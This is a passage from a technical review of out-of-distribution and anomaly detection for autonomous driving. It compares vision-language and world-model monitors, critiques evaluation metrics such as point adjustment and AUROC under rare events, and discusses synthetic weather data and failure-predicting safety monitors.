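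The comparison rule also limits what the monitor can detect in bad weather. It treats "continue" and "slow" as interchangeable, so the monitor doesn't flag a car that drives into thick fog at full speed, even if the model's output was correctly "slow". The rule has no category for sliding, so a skidding car would count as having continued, slowed or stopped.

Cosmos 3, a world model from the chip maker Nvidia, generated every clip from a written description and then estimated each car's speed and heading from the video. People checked the clips and rejected bad ones. Generated clips are useful for comparing monitors on events that nobody could safely stage, and they can expose weaknesses like the 21 missed hazards, but they can't be used to measure error rates on real roads. The normal and abnormal versions of a scenario came from separate runs of the generator, so they may also differ in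 scenery, and a monitor could use those differences to tell them apart.

The 235 clips cover only 15 families of scenarios, so the test is narrower than the number of clips suggests. After Adejumo and colleagues fine-tuned the model, the monitor was 93.6% accurate on new variants of training scenarios, but at most 73.6% accurate on groups of scenes that were new to it. They also chose part of their prompt, a reminder to distinguish real hazards from pictures of them, after trying more than 30 wordings on the same clips. This reminder raised the baseline's accuracy from 62.1% to 74.5%. Prompts evidently matter for some anomalies, but the gain might be smaller on new scenarios.

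### From a minute to half a second

The two-stage monitor took a median of 46.9 seconds per clip on an Nvidia H200, a data-centre processor. A car at 50 km/h travels about 650 metres in that time. *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (Runwal, Gajare and colleagues, 2026) studies a much faster design, in which a vision-language model checks the scene once or twice a second and hands control to a fail-safe system if it finds an anomaly.

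Cosmos-Reason1-7B judged five frames taken one second apart and answered with a single word. This took 0.485 seconds on a powerful desktop graphics card, compared with about 25 seconds per frame before optimisation. The test videos came from practice material for the British driving theory test.

The model caught 51 of 66 hazards, a recall of 77.3%, but it also raised alarms on 84 of 180 normal examples, so only 37.8% of its alarms were correct. The test started a new window every two seconds, so the same false-alarm rate in ordinary driving would produce about 840 false alarms an hour. Runwal and colleagues suggest requiring several positive results in a row, which would remove some false alarms but add delay.

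They tried to reduce the running time further with NF4, a format that stores each of the model's weights in four bits. It saved only 0.05 seconds and reduced recall to 10.6%, so they ruled it out for video.

Their safety targets are a precision of at least 80% and a recall of at least 90%. They report that the system meets the precision target, with 82.8%, but they measured this on still photographs, 79% of which showed road damage. A program that flagged every image would therefore have reached 79% precision. On video, the observer missed both targets.

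The two designs differ so much in speed partly because Adejumo and colleagues use a larger model and let it write out its reasoning before it answers. Writing out the reasoning raised their baseline's accuracy by 12.4 percentage points, so developers can't remove this step to save time without losing accuracy.

Fog and heavy rain usually last for minutes, so even a slow model could check for them, although simpler detectors can do that in milliseconds. Neither design is well suited to detecting skids. A one-second skid would appear in only one or two of the observer's five frames, too few to follow the movement.

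### When fog changes the explanation

Some driving systems are built on vision-language models and produce a short explanation with each planned path. In *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested whether a change in the explanation can reveal that the path has become unreliable. They ran Alpamayo R1, a 10-billion-parameter driving model, on 1,996 recorded scenes with and without artificial fog, darkness, excess brightness or pixel noise.

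Dense fog changed the explanation in 33.8% of scenes, and darkness in 39.0%. The planned path moved by an average of 21.8 metres when the explanation changed and 4.1 metres when it stayed the same. These distances appear to combine the differences at all 64 points of the path, which would make them about 2.7 and 0.5 metres at a typical point.

A different path isn't necessarily worse, since the average error against the path actually driven rose only from 2.00 metres to 2.09 in dense fog and 2.06 in darkness. An alarm based on changed explanations would therefore go off in many dark scenes that the model handles about as well as before.

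The method would also be hard to use on the road. Priyadershi and Frtunikj compared each foggy image with a clear copy of the same image, and a car driving in fog has only the foggy one. The car could compare explanations from one moment to the next, but these also change when the traffic changes. Each run took 8 to 15 seconds on a data-centre processor.

### Surprise in a world model

A world model can compute surprise without any written question. DreamerV3, one widely used design, keeps a compact description of the scene. Before new sensor data arrive, it assigns probabilities p to the possible descriptions, and afterwards it updates them to q. The surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two:

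surprise = q₁ ln(q₁/p₁) + q₂ ln(q₂/p₂) + …

Suppose there are only two possible descriptions, with predicted probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If the new data leave these probabilities unchanged, the surprise is zero. If the data swap them, the surprise is about 1.76.

Zollicoffer, Chopra and colleagues (2025), in *World Model Robustness via Surprise Recognition*, use a world model's surprise to identify and ignore faulty sensors. Their program calculates the surprise from each sensor alone, then switches sensors off one by one, starting with the most surprising. It keeps the combination with the lowest surprise. They trained the world model with randomly missing sensors so that a missing input would not cause surprise.

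In the CARLA simulator, researchers corrupted up to five inputs with pixel noise, glare, jitter or lag, in which a sensor keeps repeating old frames. The car using the tested method generally kept a higher driving score than cars using the comparison methods, although lag still steadily reduced its performance.

Surprise also handled faults it had not been prepared for. In a test with a single input, Zollicoffer and colleagues corrupted 75% of the observations and compared surprise with a classifier trained to recognise pixel noise. The classifier led to a better average driving score on pixel noise (572, against 242 for surprise) but a worse one on glare (−578, against 100 for surprise), though results varied widely.

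The sensor-selection test always left at least one input undamaged, whereas real fog can impair the cameras and lidar together. Several inputs were overhead maps drawn by the simulator, which a real car would have to build from its own sensors. The glare whitened the entire frame, so a simple brightness check would probably have caught it.

Choosing the least surprising combination of sensors is also risky. If a child runs into the road and only the camera detects it, the camera becomes the most surprising sensor, and the program may switch it off. A safer design would slow the car down when its sensors disagree.

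### Unfamiliar, or only hard to predict?

Prediction error can be high because a scene is unfamiliar or because several ordinary things could happen next. *Zero-Label Driving Scenario Complexity Detection via Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture* (Jaiswal, 2026) builds a score from prediction error, using 1,322 five-second recordings of real traffic. A network condenses the positions, speeds and headings of up to 21 road users into 128 numbers. It predicts these numbers for the second half of a recording from the first half, and the score is the distance between the predicted and actual numbers.

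Cars stopping at a traffic light with no vehicle ahead had the highest average score, followed by several kinds of turn. Following another car in the same lane scored lowest. Stops and turns are everyday driving, and about 80% of the scored recordings had been in the training set. A high score on a training example can't mean that the example is out of distribution. The score is at most a measure of complexity, which is how Jaiswal presents it.

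Even as a measure of complexity, the score is weak. Jaiswal counted 43.6% of the recordings as complex and ranked them all by score. The average precision, which is the share of complex recordings above a cutoff in the ranking, averaged over cutoffs, was 0.512. Chance would give 0.436, and a network with random weights gave 0.489. In the top 5% of the ranking, where a practical alarm would operate, 65.2% of the recordings were complex with the random network, against 56.1% with the trained one.

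Researchers could test whether such a score also responds to unfamiliarity by comparing the same manoeuvre in familiar and unfamiliar conditions, such as left turns on dry roads and on snow. If the snowy turns scored higher at the same speed and in similar traffic, that would be evidence that the score reflects more than complexity.

*When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (Hristov, Slavov and Vasilev, 2026) reports a controlled comparison on V-JEPA2, a network that predicts features of video. In the simulations, a ball fell towards either a solid platform or an opening, then stopped or kept falling, so each movement was physically possible in one setting and impossible in the other. The average prediction error was higher for stopping in both settings, even though stopping was possible at the platform. A threshold chosen on separate scenes flagged about 69% of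 the possible events.

The error therefore correlated more with the type of movement than with whether the movement was physically plausible. If the same holds on roads, a car braking normally could produce a higher error than one sliding smoothly across ice.

In their tests on other short videos, darkening a whole clip lowered the average error, a problem shared with VAEs, whose reconstruction error can also fall in darkness. Repeating one frame throughout a clip raised the error, which could help detect a frozen camera, although stationary traffic could again cause false alarms.

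World models can also be too confident about ordinary traffic. In *DriveOddsBench*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) had eleven models each generate 16 possible continuations per scene for 200 real driving scenes. They measured quantities such as the distance to the vehicle ahead in the generated and real videos. If reality and the 16 continuations came from the same distribution, the real value would be the highest or lowest of the 17 in 2/17 (11.8%) of cases. Conformal p-values rely on the same ranking argument.

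The real value lay outside the generated range in 28% to 61% of cases. A detector that treated every such case as abnormal would raise two to five times as many false alarms as expected. Engineers could restore the intended rate by calibrating on real drives, but with the higher threshold the detector would miss more abnormal events. The rate was 29.5% for one of the models, Cosmos3-Nano, the version of Cosmos 3 that generated the clips for Adejumo and colleagues. This is another reason not to estimate real-world frequencies from generated video.

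World models may be most useful for detecting skids, if they also receive the car's steering and braking commands. On ice, the car no longer moves as commanded, so the model's prediction should be wrong. Hristov and colleagues tested three such models on simple simulated tasks and found that their prediction errors grew when they received the wrong action. Colour changes also increased the errors, so snow could trigger an alarm even while the tyres still grip. Electronic stability control already compares a car's steering with its measured rotation, so a world model would have to detect skids earlier or more reliably to justify the extra computation.

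### What is unfamiliar to a model trained on the web?

*OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for vision-language models, calls the boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) data "ill-defined" for models trained on large, varied datasets. Researchers traditionally create OOD tests from object types missing from the training set, but nobody can verify that a type is missing from web-scale data. Weather poses the same problem, since the training images almost certainly include foggy streets, though perhaps not foggy streets filmed at night from a car.

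A separate monitor is meant to detect what is unfamiliar to the driving model, but a vision-language monitor has no information about that model's training data unless engineers supply it. In their example prompt, Runwal and colleagues ask whether a scene violates normal driving expectations. A snowy street in Minneapolis doesn't, so the monitor may accept it even if the fleet has driven only in Phoenix.

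The definition is harder to apply when the driving model builds on a web-trained network, as Alpamayo R1 does. Engineers can still define OOD relative to the driving recordings used to train it to plan paths, because they can list those recordings. But the model may handle a scene outside those recordings well because of its earlier training, so engineers also need to measure its driving errors in fog, glare and snow directly.

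Conformal calibration on the fleet's ordinary drives is also still possible, as long as the model was not trained on them. The non-conformity score could be the probability that a vision-language model assigns to the answer "Anomaly". A low p-value then means that this probability is higher for the scene than for nearly all of the fleet's ordinary driving.

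## How is detection scored when the events are rare?

Most of the results so far come from tests in which unfamiliar windows are common, sometimes more common than ordinary ones. Unfamiliar windows are rare on real roads, so false alarms matter far more there than in these tests.

At a given threshold, *recall* (also called the detection rate or true-positive rate) is the share of OOD windows that the detector flags, and *precision* is the share of flagged windows that are OOD. The *false-positive rate* is the share of ordinary windows that the detector flags.

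Lowering the threshold raises both recall and the false-positive rate, so papers either report one at a fixed value of the other or summarise all thresholds in a single number. The false-positive rate at 95% detection uses the threshold that catches 95% of OOD windows. AUROC is the area under the curve of recall against the false-positive rate, and equals the probability that a random OOD window scores higher than a random ordinary one. The *area under the precision-recall curve* (AUPRC) is the average precision as recall rises from 0 to 100%.

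Suppose a test has two OOD windows and eight ordinary ones, and the OOD windows have the highest and fourth-highest scores. They outscore the ordinary windows in 14 of 16 pairs, so the AUROC is 87.5%. Precision is 100% when the detector has caught one OOD window and 50% when it has caught both, so the AUPRC is about 75%. If each ordinary window were replaced with 100 that have the same score, the AUROC would still be 87.5%, but the detector would have to flag 200 ordinary windows before it caught the second OOD window. Precision at that point would drop to 1%, and the AUPRC to about 50%.

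### "Positive" can mean ordinary

Papers differ on which class they call positive. Kaur and colleagues count in-distribution windows as positive, so their "true negative rate at 95% true positive rate" is the share of OOD windows detected when 95% of in-distribution windows are accepted. Many other papers count OOD as positive. Swapping the classes doesn't change the AUROC, but it can greatly change the other metrics.

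For example, suppose ordinary scores follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and OOD scores follow a bell curve with mean 3 and standard deviation 3. The AUROC is 83%. If OOD is the positive class, catching 95% of OOD windows requires a threshold of about −1.9, and 97% of ordinary windows score above that. If ordinary is the positive class, accepting 95% of ordinary windows requires a threshold of about 1.6, and 33% of OOD windows score below that. A table could report either 97% or 33% as the same detector's "false-positive rate at 95% true-positive rate".

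AUPRC also depends on which class is treated as positive. If one window in 1,000 is OOD, a random score has an AUPRC of about 0.1% when OOD is the positive class and about 99.9% when ordinary is.

Even the operating point can be unclear. Kaur and colleagues write that 95% of ordinary windows pass in their weather test, but the heading of their results table gives 90%.

### One abnormal window in 1,000

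Precision depends on how common OOD windows are. *Evaluation Strategy of Time-series Anomaly Detection with Decay Function* (2023) derives it from recall and the share of anomalous data. With s as the share of OOD windows and FPR as the false-positive rate, the formula is

precision = recall × s / [recall × s + FPR × (1 − s)]

A detector that catches 95% of OOD windows and flags 5% of ordinary ones will be wrong most times it flags a window if only one window in 1,000 is OOD. In 100,000 windows, it correctly flags 95 of the 100 OOD windows and wrongly flags 4,995 of the 99,900 ordinary ones. Only 95 of its 5,090 flags are correct, a precision of about 1.9%. For half of its flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall more than 50-fold, to about 0.095%.

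At 20 frames a second, a 5% false-positive rate per frame means 3,600 false detections an hour.

A detector with an AUROC of 95% can still raise mostly false alarms when OOD events are rare. If both classes of scores follow bell curves of equal width, such a detector can catch half of the OOD windows at a false-positive rate of 1%. Its precision is then 98% in a test with equal numbers of each class, but under 5% when only one window in 1,000 is OOD.

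The mix of OOD and normal data in a test set can therefore make precision look much better than it would be on the road. Kaur and colleagues' skid test has 100 drifting clips and 34 normal ones. If the windows divide in the same proportion, a program that flags every window has a precision of about 75%. Researchers can avoid this problem by reporting recall and the false-positive rate, which let readers calculate precision for any share of OOD windows.

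### Counting events instead of windows

Recall depends on whether a test counts windows or events. At ten windows a second, a two-minute fog bank spans 1,200 windows and a one-second skid spans about ten, though each is one event. Suppose a test drive contains one such fog bank and nine such skids. A detector that flags the entire fog bank and misses every skid has a recall of 93% by window and 10% by event. Another detector that flags only one window in each event has a recall of 0.8% by window and 100% by event.

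*DQE* (2026) finds that most metrics for time-series anomaly detection give more credit for covering many points of one event than for finding every event. Labellers also often have to judge exactly where an event starts and ends, and scores that count points change with their choice.

*Strong Linear Baselines Strike Back* (2026) treats each unbroken run of abnormal readings as one event and counts it as detected if any flag falls inside it. False alarms need a similar rule, such as joining consecutive flagged windows into one alarm. If each false alarm lasts two seconds, the 3,600 false detections an hour become 90 false alarms. This is still far too many for a car that slows down at each one, but it is a better measure of the problem.

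When detection is scored by event, an alarm that never stops can get perfect recall and perfect precision, because it overlaps every event and counts as a single alarm. *No Scale Left Behind* (2026) describes one remedy, which is to combine recall by event with precision by time point. A simpler remedy for cars is to report the share of ordinary driving time that the detector spends in alarm, alongside the number of false alarms per hour.

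Range-based scores give partial credit. In the version that Sarfraz, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, use, the credit for an event of length L that k separate alarms overlap is

credit = share of the event covered × (1 − 1/L)ᵏ⁻¹

The credit is 0.6 if one alarm covers six of an event's ten windows, but 0.49 if three short alarms cover six in total. Penalizing fragmented alarms suits driving, because a flickering alarm could make the car switch repeatedly between normal and cautious driving.

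### One hit for the whole event

Researchers have often scored time-series anomaly detection with a much more generous rule called *point adjustment*. If the detector flags any point of an event, the evaluator marks every point of that event as correctly flagged, then calculates precision, recall and F1 (their harmonic mean). In a small example from *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Time-series* (2022), this raises the F1 of the same predictions from 0.32 to 0.85.

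The justification, according to *Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023), is that a human operator who receives one alert can examine the surrounding data and find the whole anomaly. That is reasonable for an engineer reviewing server logs, but a car has to respond while the event is happening.

Point adjustment also rewards random guessing. Suppose a drive has 50 minutes of ordinary weather and five fog banks of two minutes each, at ten windows a second. A program that flags 0.5% of windows at random will flag about six in each fog bank on average, and has only a 0.2% chance of missing a given bank entirely. After point adjustment, nearly all 6,000 foggy windows count as correctly flagged, against about 150 false positives, or three per minute of ordinary weather. The F1 is about 99%, compared with 1% without the adjustment.

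*Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (2021) showed in theory and by experiment that a random score can match the best published methods in this way. Sarfraz and colleagues repeated the comparison with seven published detectors. On sensor data from a water-treatment plant, a random score had an adjusted F1 of 0.963, while the best of the seven had 0.941. The random score also came first on both versions of a water-distribution dataset and third on a server dataset.

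Without adjustment, the random score's F1 on the water-treatment data was 0.218. A program that flags every reading would get almost exactly the same, because about 12% of the readings are anomalous. (Sarfraz and colleagues write that their random program flags each reading with a probability of 0.5. Their figures fit better with a random score cut at its most favourable threshold, since flagging half of all readings would give an adjusted F1 of only about 0.36.)

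They also found that a simple linear method, principal component analysis, had a higher unadjusted F1 than all seven detectors on all of these datasets. Point adjustment had hidden this, so researchers could report progress with more complicated networks that were no better at finding anomalies. None of the data came from cars, but driving researchers could make the same mistake if they used the same scoring.

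### Choosing the best of several attempts

Newer metrics are stricter. For example, PA%K counts a whole event as detected only if the detector flags at least K% of it. Affiliation scores give credit for flags close to an event, and other metrics average the AUROC or AUPRC over different timing tolerances.

*Did We Actually Fix It?* (Lyu, 2026) tested 11 of these replacement metrics with programs that had no information about where the anomalies were. The main test used 250 single-signal recordings with one anomaly each. Lyu counted a metric as having failed on a recording if such a program scored at least 90% of the best score from six real detectors.

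With one random attempt per recording, no metric was fooled on more than 11% of the recordings. When the best of three attempts was reported, affiliation F1 was fooled on a quarter of the recordings, and with the best of 41, on 98%. Metrics based on AUROC were fooled on more than a quarter with the best of 9 to 11 attempts, and on at least 60% with the best of 41. PA%K and most metrics based on precision and recall stayed between 6% and 14%.

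The difference arises because a random score's AUPRC stays close to the share of anomalous data, which was typically 0.34%, while its AUROC varies widely around 0.50 when there is only one event. The random score that did best on AUROC was a random walk, which drifts slowly up and down. If it happens to be high during the only event, it looks like a good detector. Across recordings, the best attempt had a median AUROC of 0.90.

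This matters for driving because camera-based scores also drift slowly as the scenery changes, and many tests contain few events. Lyu's study is a single-author preprint using non-driving data, and its result varied between datasets. On the NAB collection, even some precision-recall metrics were misleading on a quarter or more of the recordings at 41 attempts. Still, the warning applies to any researcher who tries many settings on the test data and reports the best, as Cai and Koutsoukos may have done with their alarm thresholds.

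### Delay means little without a false-alarm rate

If a metric gives full credit for a single hit anywhere in an event, an alarm at the start of a fog bank scores the same as one two minutes later. *Formally Exploring Time-Series Anomaly Detection Evaluation Metrics* (2025) notes that most metrics account poorly for detection delay. *A Problem-Oriented Taxonomy of Evaluation Metrics for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) calls a metric timely if it gives less credit the further a detection is from the start of the event. *Strong Linear Baselines Strike Back* counts an event as detected only if the alarm comes within the event's first five time steps, which would be half a second at ten windows a second.

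A short average delay can be misleading because frequent false alarms shorten it. A program that flags 5% of windows at random lets 19 pass, on average, before its first flag. In Kaur and colleagues' fog test, where they say the detectors flag 5% of ordinary windows, the β-VAE's average delay was 19.7 windows, so it found the fog no sooner than random flagging would have. The reconstruction VAE took 33 windows and the optical-flow detector 5.4, while CODiT flagged the first foggy window every time.

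Leaving out missed events also shortens the average delay. A detector that finds only the two easiest of ten events, after 0.2 seconds each, has a shorter average delay than one that finds all ten after a second each. The share of all events detected within set times, such as half a second, one second and five seconds, is more informative because missed events lower every figure.

If a false alarm is already sounding when the fog begins, the recorded delay is zero. The evaluator should count only alarms that start after the shift as detections, and treat earlier ones as false alarms.

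### Many windows, few drives

Because neighbouring windows share most of their frames, error bars that treat each window as a separate piece of evidence are much too narrow.

Suppose the 34 normal clips in the skid test contain 100 windows each, and a detector wrongly flags 5% of the 3,400 windows. If the windows were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about 0.7 percentage points. With correlation r between windows from the same clip and m windows per clip, the effective number of windows is

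effective number = total number / [1 + (m − 1) × r]

For r = 0.3, the 3,400 windows are equivalent to only about 110 independent ones, and the margin of error grows to about four points. If all windows in a clip gave the same result, the margin would be more than seven points.

Researchers can estimate realistic error bars without knowing r. They draw 34 clips at random from the original 34, allowing repeats, and recalculate the result. They repeat this about a thousand times, and the spread of the results shows the uncertainty. If several clips come from the same drive, they should draw whole drives rather than individual clips.

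Kaur and colleagues used the same 27 clear-weather drives in their tests on fog, snow and night. If those drives are unusually easy to recognise as normal, the detector looks better in all three tests. High scores in all three are therefore weaker evidence that the detector works than if each test had used different clear-weather drives.

### What zero false alarms can prove

Settings that raised no false alarms in the simulated braking test could still produce up to about 14 an hour in continuous use, because the 108 ordinary episodes add up to less than 13 minutes of driving. This is the upper limit at 95% confidence. If false alarms occur independently at a rate of λ per hour, the probability of none in T hours is e^(−λT), which falls to 5% when λ is about 3/T. For settings with two false alarms, the limit is 30 an hour.

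The same calculation shows how much ordinary driving a team would need to support a claim about its mean time to false alarm.

| Claim, at 95% confidence | Hours needed with no false alarms | Hours needed with one |
|---|---|---|
| At most one an hour | 3 | 4.7 |
| At most one a day | 72 | 114 |
| At most one in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4,700 |

These hours also have to be representative. Three thousand hours on one motorway would be weak evidence about false alarms in tunnels or city traffic. The braking test was similarly narrow, since every episode was an approach to a stopped car.

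The evidence on missed events is also limited. A detector that caught all 92 rainy episodes could still miss about 3% of such episodes in the long run.

Ordinary driving is much easier to collect than abnormal events. A team can measure false alarms by replaying thousands of hours of fleet recordings through the detector, and measure recall on a smaller set of real or staged events. The test set doesn't need a realistic mix of ordinary driving and abnormal events, because the team can combine the results with an estimate of how often such events occur on the road.

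### Painted, simulated and real weather

Kaur and colleagues used software to add fog, snow and darkness to the same 27 simulated drives that served as normal examples. Because the route, traffic and camera are identical, only the added effects can explain a difference in scores. But the detector may recognise traces of the software instead of the weather. Researchers could check this by processing the normal clips too, for example by adding barely visible fog, and testing whether their scores rise.

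Fog also has to thicken with distance to look right. The share of light that reaches the camera from an object at distance d is

t = e^(−βd)

where β is about 3 divided by the visibility. If the visibility is 100 metres, about 74% of the light arrives from a car 10 metres away, but only 22% from one 50 metres away. Software that adds the same haze everywhere produces a picture that no real fog would. A detector may then flag it for the wrong reason.

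Newer generators handle some effects better. *RealWeather* (2026) adds puddles and reflections while keeping the original traffic scene, although an earlier stage of its training sometimes turned glare in real images into unnatural rain or snow. Its examples of unusual weather are judged by eye, so they are weak evidence that a detector would respond to generated weather as it does to real weather.

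Simulated rain can leave the car's grip on the road unchanged, as it did in the braking test. Such a test can show that a detector recognises rain, but not that it recognises a car sliding on a wet road. Other drivers also slow down and leave larger gaps in real rain. Clips with rain painted on can't show this because the traffic was recorded or simulated in dry weather.

Real adverse-weather collections such as ACDC and Seeing Through Fog avoid these problems but are often small. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that Foggy Driving contains only 101 real images. If a detector flagged 96 of them, its true detection rate could be from about 89% to 98%. Detection delay also can't be measured on still images, and a set with only foggy images provides no information about false alarms.

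SHIFT, a synthetic driving dataset, can be confused with Shifts, described earlier, which contains the recorded movements of real traffic. A good result on one is not evidence that a method will do well on the other.

*Open-Weather Robust 3D Detection via Dual-Critic Diffusion Alignment* (2026) tests networks that locate objects in 3D, using a design that OOD researchers could copy. Its data come from K-Radar, which covers seven real weather conditions, including fog, sleet and heavy snow. One test trains the networks on normal weather and light snow, then tests them on heavy snow. An OOD detector fitted to the same two conditions would have to recognise a more severe form of familiar weather, which is harder and more realistic than separating sunshine from a blizzard. The paper also trains networks on synthetic weather and tests them directly on the real conditions, which shows how much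 of their performance carries over.

Tests with unknown objects often leave out weather. *ClimaOoD* (2025) says that Fishyscapes, a widely used benchmark for detecting these objects, covers only city scenes in clear weather. On *ClimaOoD*'s own synthetic scenes, bad weather lowered one method's AUROC on city streets only from 98.1% to 97.8%. In tunnels and at night, average precision fell by three to five points. The scenes differ, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that conditions may matter even when AUROC barely changes.

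### A reporting protocol

Papers on OOD detection for driving would be much easier to compare if they reported the following:

1. The conditions in the training data, the point at which a shift begins (such as visibility below 50 metres), and which class counts as positive.
2. How the researchers chose the threshold, on drives separate from the test, and how many settings and training runs they tried.
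3. False alarms per hour and the share of ordinary driving spent in alarm, with the number of hours and separate drives.
4. The share of all events detected within several time limits, separately for each kind of weather or motion.
5. AUROC and AUPRC, with the share of OOD windows in the test and without point adjustment.
6. Error bars from resampling whole drives.
7. The same results for a random score and a simple check of brightness and contrast.
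8. Separate results for painted, simulated and real weather.

Detectors should also be compared at the same false-alarm rate. *Physics-Constrained Digital Twins for Sensor Integrity in Urban Pedestrian Flow* (Mogollon Gutierrez, Ghasemi and colleagues, 2026) does this for detectors of falsified pedestrian counts. For cars, useful rates would be one false alarm an hour and one every 100 hours.

Suppose a detector raises three false alarms in 300 hours of ordinary driving, and detects 32 of 40 fog banks within two seconds and 38 within ten. At 95% confidence, it raises no more than one false alarm every 39 hours. If a car meets one fog bank every 20 hours, about 83% of the alarms will be correct at the measured false-alarm rate and the ten-second detection rate. This percentage depends on how common fog is, so readers can recalculate it for their own region.

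## Does an alarm predict danger, and does it come in time?

A detector that detects every fog bank on a route is of little use if the car drives safely through most of them, or if the alarm comes too late for the rest. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) uses a simulated cart that has to balance a pole, and shows how weakly unfamiliarity and danger can be related.

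Lin and colleagues tested a small neural network that balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. The system counts as safe while the pole stays within 12 degrees of vertical and the cart stays near the centre of its track. They varied gravity and the pole's length and mass, and measured how probable the resulting movements were under the training conditions. For many settings this probability dropped sharply even though the pole stayed well within its limits. On average the network coped with changes in mass, but it did worse as gravity increased and at certain pole lengths. An alarm based on that probability would have flagged many harmless settings along with the harmful ones.

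### Predicting the failure itself

Researchers can instead judge a monitor by the failures it predicts. In *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Stocco, Weiss and colleagues (2020) added rain, fog, snow and darkness to a driving simulator and tested whether alarms came before the car crashed or left the road. Their monitor, SelfOracle, predicted 77% of these failures, up to six seconds ahead. Its score, an autoencoder's reconstruction error, was much like those described earlier for rain, but the study was new in judging alarms by whether a failure followed.

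Later monitors took their scores from the driving network. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) measured how much the steering output varied between several trained networks, or between runs of one network with random parts switched off. In the same simulator, both methods warned several seconds before failures and did better than autoencoders. This fits the results on Shifts, where ensembles were better at finding errors than at recognising OOD scenes.

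Lin and colleagues' monitor doesn't score unfamiliarity at all. It predicts the car's path over the next five steps and calculates a safety margin:

margin = smallest predicted distance to an obstacle − required distance

Suppose the required distance is 0.3 metres and the car's closest predicted approach to a wall is 0.45 metres. The margin is then 0.15 metres, so the car is safe if the prediction is exactly right. This margin is a *robustness value* from signal temporal logic, a formal language for rules about how signals may change over time. Engineers could also use it for other rules, such as staying slow until the car is far enough from an obstacle.

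The monitor keeps an allowance for prediction error. Five steps after each prediction, it compares the predicted margin with the actual one and stores the difference. It sets the allowance to cover about 90% of the stored differences, and raises an alarm when the predicted margin is smaller than the allowance. If the allowance is 0.2 metres, a predicted margin of 0.15 metres triggers an alarm.

The monitor adjusts the allowance with adaptive conformal prediction. Let δₜ be the share of past errors that the allowance leaves uncovered, starting at 0.1. After each comparison,

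δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + 0.005 × (0.1 − eₜ)

where eₜ is 1 if the latest error exceeded the allowance and 0 otherwise. A single excess lowers δ by 0.0045, and it takes nine errors within the allowance to raise it back.

This kind of adjustment can stop an OOD detector from raising an alarm in fog, but here it makes the monitor more cautious. If fog makes the predictions worse, the allowance grows and the monitor raises more alarms.

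This comes with a guarantee for any shift, however large. With Lin and colleagues' settings, the average probability over T steps that the allowance covers the error is at least 0.9 − 21/T. This bound is 79.5% after 200 steps and gives no assurance for the first 23. It is also an average over time, so it can hold even if the allowance is too small on most bends. Lin and colleagues saw sudden drops in coverage at difficult places such as sharp corners.

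A growing allowance would eventually produce constant alarms. To limit this, the method saves the stretches of driving that it predicted badly, groups similar ones and trains another predictor for each group. During driving, it uses whichever predictor best fits the latest movements. It keeps the old predictors because a network retrained on corners no longer predicted the straights well.

### How well the method predicts collisions

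Lin and colleagues tested the monitor on two simulated vehicles. One was a model racing car that steers through corridors 1.5 metres wide using 21 lidar beams. The other was a race car on a two-lane track with other vehicles. The table shows the most severe shift of each type. "Warning" is the average number of steps between the alarm and the violation, with a maximum of five.

| Shift | Monitor | Recall | Precision | Warning |
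|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five lidar beams missing | Prediction alone | 48% | 100% | 2.9 |
| | With allowance | 56% | 92% | 3.1 |
| | With allowance and retraining | 94% | 76% | 4.8 |
| Noisy lidar beams | Prediction alone | 79% | 97% | 4.0 |
| | With allowance | 96% | 61% | 4.8 |
| | With allowance and retraining | 98% | 79% | 4.9 |
| Up to five other vehicles instead of one | Prediction alone | 82% | 71% | 4.2 |
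| | With allowance | 97% | 54% | 4.9 |
| | With allowance and retraining | 98% | 59% | 4.9 |

The full method caught at least 94% of violations in all three tests and usually gave nearly the maximum warning. But retraining can't help when a car first meets a new condition, because the monitor has to collect its mistakes before it can be retrained. A car that had just lost five lidar beams would have to rely on the allowance alone, which raised recall from 48% to 56%.

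Retraining also depended on recorded crashes. When retraining for the missing beams, Lin and colleagues gave 80% of the weight to runs that ended in a crash. Crashes are easy to produce in a simulator, but a manufacturer can't collect real ones for every new kind of weather.

Lin and colleagues also report better results than *robust conformal prediction*, an earlier method that widens the allowance in advance to cover shifts of limited size. This comparison is hard to interpret because a wider allowance should cover at least as many errors as an ordinary one, yet on the model car's in-distribution runs the robust method covered 41% and ordinary conformal prediction covered 92%. Lin and colleagues attribute the low coverage to shifts larger than the robust method permits, but such shifts wouldn't make it cover less than the ordinary method.

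The biggest limitation for bad weather is that the monitor receives the exact positions of the car and every obstacle. The missing and noisy beams impaired only the network that steers. On a real road, fog can hide a stopped lorry from both the driving software and the monitor. The monitor would then calculate a comfortable margin until the car hit the lorry.

### The case for watching the input

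An input monitor can raise an alarm in that situation because it only has to detect that the picture has become pale and flat, not find the lorry. Manufacturers can also train it on ordinary driving data, which they have plenty of, without any examples of failure.

An out-of-distribution alarm can also come before errors become large. In Cai and Koutsoukos's braking test, the distance estimates were still fairly accurate just after the rain exceeded the training range, so a monitor triggered by prediction errors would leave less time to respond.

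Dario and colleagues describe a third option, checking the driving model's output for inconsistencies. One such monitor looks for objects that change label or disappear from one frame to the next. It could flag a vehicle ahead that the software loses in glare, but not one it never detected.

Alarms based on the input can come early, but most of them may be unnecessary. Suppose a car that doesn't slow down has an accident in one of every 500 fog banks, and slowing down prevents half of these accidents. Even a perfect fog detector then raises 1,000 alarms for each accident it prevents. If the car lost a minute each time, the delay would total about 17 hours per accident prevented, which is probably worthwhile. Stopping at the roadside 1,000 times would be much harder to justify and could itself cause accidents.

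An alarm has to predict danger more reliably to justify a full stop than to justify slowing down as a precaution. Engineers could let an input alarm alone slow the car, but require a second sign of trouble, such as detected objects disappearing, before it stops.

### From the edge of the fog to a standstill

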